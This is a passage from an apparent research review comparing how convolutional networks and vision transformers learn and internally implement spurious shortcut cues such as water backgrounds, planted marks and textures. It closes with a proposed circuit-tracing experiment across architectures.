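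In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and a ViT trained on labels. At each step, they turned one network's final-layer activations into sparse features and used those features to rebuild the activations of all three. Features that serve only one network do little to reduce the total error, so training favours shared ones.

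More than 1,000 of the 6,144 features were about equally active in the three networks. The features that fired together most often also contributed most to the reconstructed activations (r = 0.89 among frequent features), which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that important concepts are universal. Part of that correlation is expected, however, because a feature that is active on many patches has a higher average activity, which increases its contribution, and more chances to fire together with its counterparts. Only 23 to 38 percent of the shared features had a close match in an autoencoder trained on one network alone, so the list of shared features also depends on the autoencoder used.

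All three networks are transformers, and the study did not examine a shortcut. It found some features that were active in only one network, including features for text in SigLIP. Written words mislead CLIP, so a method that looks only for shared features could miss the ones that matter for a shortcut based on text.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, covering 162 networks, 99 of them convolutional and 51 transformers. For each network, they measured the similarity between its representations of every pair of 22,248 object photographs. They split each network's similarities into 50 dimensions and scored each dimension by how well it matched its best counterpart in the other networks. The highest score was 0.54, against a ceiling of about 0.84 for repeated runs on the same network.

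Among 64 networks trained on ImageNet labels, architecture had no significant effect on these scores (p = 0.33 after correction), which measure how widely a network's dimensions recur across all 162 networks. This does not show that the two families have the same dimensions, because they could score alike while sharing different dimensions with the other networks.

People could interpret most of the widely shared dimensions, and 80 percent of those reflected object concepts, alone or mixed with visual appearance. Raters could not interpret 78 percent of the least shared dimensions. If shortcuts follow this pattern, an object cue such as a bird feeder should have a counterpart in another network more often than a cue that the first network stores idiosyncratically. Mahner and colleagues did not test this, and they compared representations near the output, not the paths that lead there.

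None of these projects traced a spurious cue through two architectures. SpuFix came closest by transferring spurious directions from a ResNet-50 to a ViT-B, but the transfer covered only the penultimate layer and brought only a small gain.

### Similar steps, different machinery

Curve detection is the best example of a circuit that recurs across architectures. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim and colleagues labelled curve detectors in the second layer of a ViT, each tuned to one angle and together covering the full circle. They then traced what activates a later-layer detector for the upper half of a curve. Features for colour contrast fed a line detector, line detectors fed a curve detector, and curves and lines combined into the final feature. Olah's group had found the same progression in InceptionV1.

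The resemblance is based on one feature and a visual comparison. The weights of InceptionV1 show how that network combines lines. Kim and colleagues average over tokens, so their circuit shows which features come first in the ViT but not how it combines lines in different patches. The two networks could therefore go through the same stages but combine lines differently.

The choice of unit affects even the list of stages. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), InceptionV1 has one continuous representation of a curve's angle, which neurons and sparse features both split up and a multidimensional feature keeps whole. Two networks with the same representation might therefore appear to have different detectors because it was split differently in each, or similar detectors because the same autoencoder split it.

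The difference could matter for a shortcut. Suppose a ResNet and a ViT both raise a class score when an image shows water. The ResNet has a water channel that is 1 at every position showing water and 0 elsewhere, and the network averages this channel over the image. The ViT has a head that gives each water patch about 20 times as much attention as any other patch, and each water patch has a value of 1.

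| Water covers | ResNet: average of the water channel | ViT: output of the water head |
|---|---|---|
| 140 of 196 patches | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 40 of 196 patches | 0.20 | 0.84 |

On the usual Waterbirds images, with water all around the bird, both networks show a strong background shortcut. Removing most of the water reduces the cue signal by about 70 percent in the ResNet and 15 percent in the ViT. Neither comparing accuracy on the four groups nor finding a "water" unit in both networks would reveal this difference.

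### Which architecture takes up shortcuts more readily

Controlled comparisons disagree about how much of a shortcut each architecture learns, which is a separate question from how the network implements it. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned Vision Transformers and ResNet-based BiT networks on Waterbirds. They also put the same bird on both land and water backgrounds and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same. The table compares networks of similar size, with about 22 and 24 million weights.

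| Pretraining data | Network | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT ResNet-50 | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-S/16 | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT ResNet-50 | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The transformer's worst-group accuracy was about 10 points higher than the convolutional network's with the larger pretraining set, but about 17 points lower with the smaller one. DeiT, the transformer pretrained on the smaller set, has the same architecture as ViT but was trained with different image augmentation, so dataset size may not explain the whole reversal. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' success after large-scale pretraining to better generalisation from the few training examples where the shortcut fails. They also found that limiting attention to nearby patches made the transformers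 much less robust.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every image in four small datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The square's position indicated the class. They trained convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and fully connected networks, then compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. The transformers lost the most accuracy without it, followed by the fully connected networks and then the convolutional networks.

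This cue probably favours that result. A convolution responds the same way wherever the square is, as with Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons, while a ViT's tokens carry position codes. The experiment therefore supports a claim about position-dependent cues, but a claim about shortcuts in general would require tests with other kinds of cue.

The order can change when texture is the cue. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in textures that matched the digit's class with probability p. They trained a small convolutional network and a small attention-based one, fine-tuned both for one epoch on data with a strong texture cue, and tested them on digits with the wrong texture.

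| Probability that texture matches the digit in early training | Convolutional network | Attention-based network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.3% | 95.4% |
| 1.00 | 3.2% | 48.0% |

The attention-based network was more accurate in both conditions, and both networks got much worse as the texture became more reliable. The advantage did not hold on an easier task with four shapes and four textures, where, after ordinary training, the convolutional network had 5.6 percent accuracy on conflicting images and a small ViT had 3.8 percent.

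Park and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen features from several pretrained networks, including ResNets, ConvNeXt, ViT, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They used CIFAR-10 images with a texture laid over them. Average accuracy on images whose texture conflicted with their class fell from 56.9 percent when the texture was uninformative in training to 11.4 percent when it always matched the class. These averages do not rank the architectures, but they show that accuracy can depend heavily on how reliable the cue is, so any comparison between architecture families has to hold that reliability fixed.

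### What else differs between the networks

Model size can matter as much as architecture. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet-21k pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.7 percent for the smallest ViT to 89.3 percent for the largest, a larger difference than that between ViT-S and the ResNet-50. With ImageNet-1k pretraining, the largest DeiT did slightly worse than the middle one (44.6 against 46.7 percent), so an experiment has to vary both size and pretraining to separate their effects.

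The effect of patch size is largely untested, since Ghosal and colleagues kept it at 16 pixels throughout, but it probably matters. Kim and colleagues describe a feature in the first layer of their ViT that detects an L-shaped corner only when the corner fits inside one patch. A small stamp could therefore be easy or hard for a ViT to detect depending on where it falls on the patch grid.

Differences between architectures may also come from the optimizer. Suhail and Sethi found that higher learning rates increased reliance on the square in all three types of network, but they did not compare optimizers. Tsoy and Konstantinov did, and found that the choice between SGD and AdamW explained more of the variation in where core features were lost than the architecture did. Researchers usually train transformers with AdamW and older convolutional networks with SGD, so comparing networks under their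 usual training setups mixes the effects of optimizer and architecture.

### An experiment that could answer the question

No study appears to have run one circuit-finding method on a VGG, a ResNet and a ViT that learned the same cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov used the same cues in four architectures, but they measured blocks. Anani and colleagues ran one circuit search on ResNets and a ViT-B/16, but they looked for class circuits and did not plant a cue. A study that combined the two would go as follows:

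1. Pretrain a VGG-style network, a ResNet and a ViT of similar size on the same images, with the same image alterations. Train each with both SGD and AdamW.
2. Fine-tune them on two cues, a background and a small mark in a fixed position, at three levels of reliability, one of which makes the cue uninformative. With five random seeds, this gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 180 networks.
3. Measure the cue effect on image pairs that differ only in the cue. Compare circuits between networks with a similar effect, since a weak shortcut may use fewer units than a strong one.
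4. Trace the circuit in each network with the same patching procedure. Do this once with the network's own units and once with sparse features trained under the same settings, to see whether the conclusions depend on the unit.
5. Run the removal and insertion tests, with many random sets of units as controls.
6. Compare where the cue effect arises, using the spread between seeds as the yardstick for a difference between architectures.
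7. Change the cue in ways that played no part in the search, such as shrinking the lake, moving the mark or shifting it across the patch grid. Check whether the circuits predict each network's response.

The last step gives the most direct evidence about mechanism. If the cue effect shrinks in proportion to the lake in the ResNet but stays nearly constant in the ViT, the two networks have learned the same shortcut but compute it differently. A repair that weakens every patch's contribution equally could then work well in the ResNet but leave most of the shortcut in the ViT, where a few remaining patches of water would be enough to trigger it.
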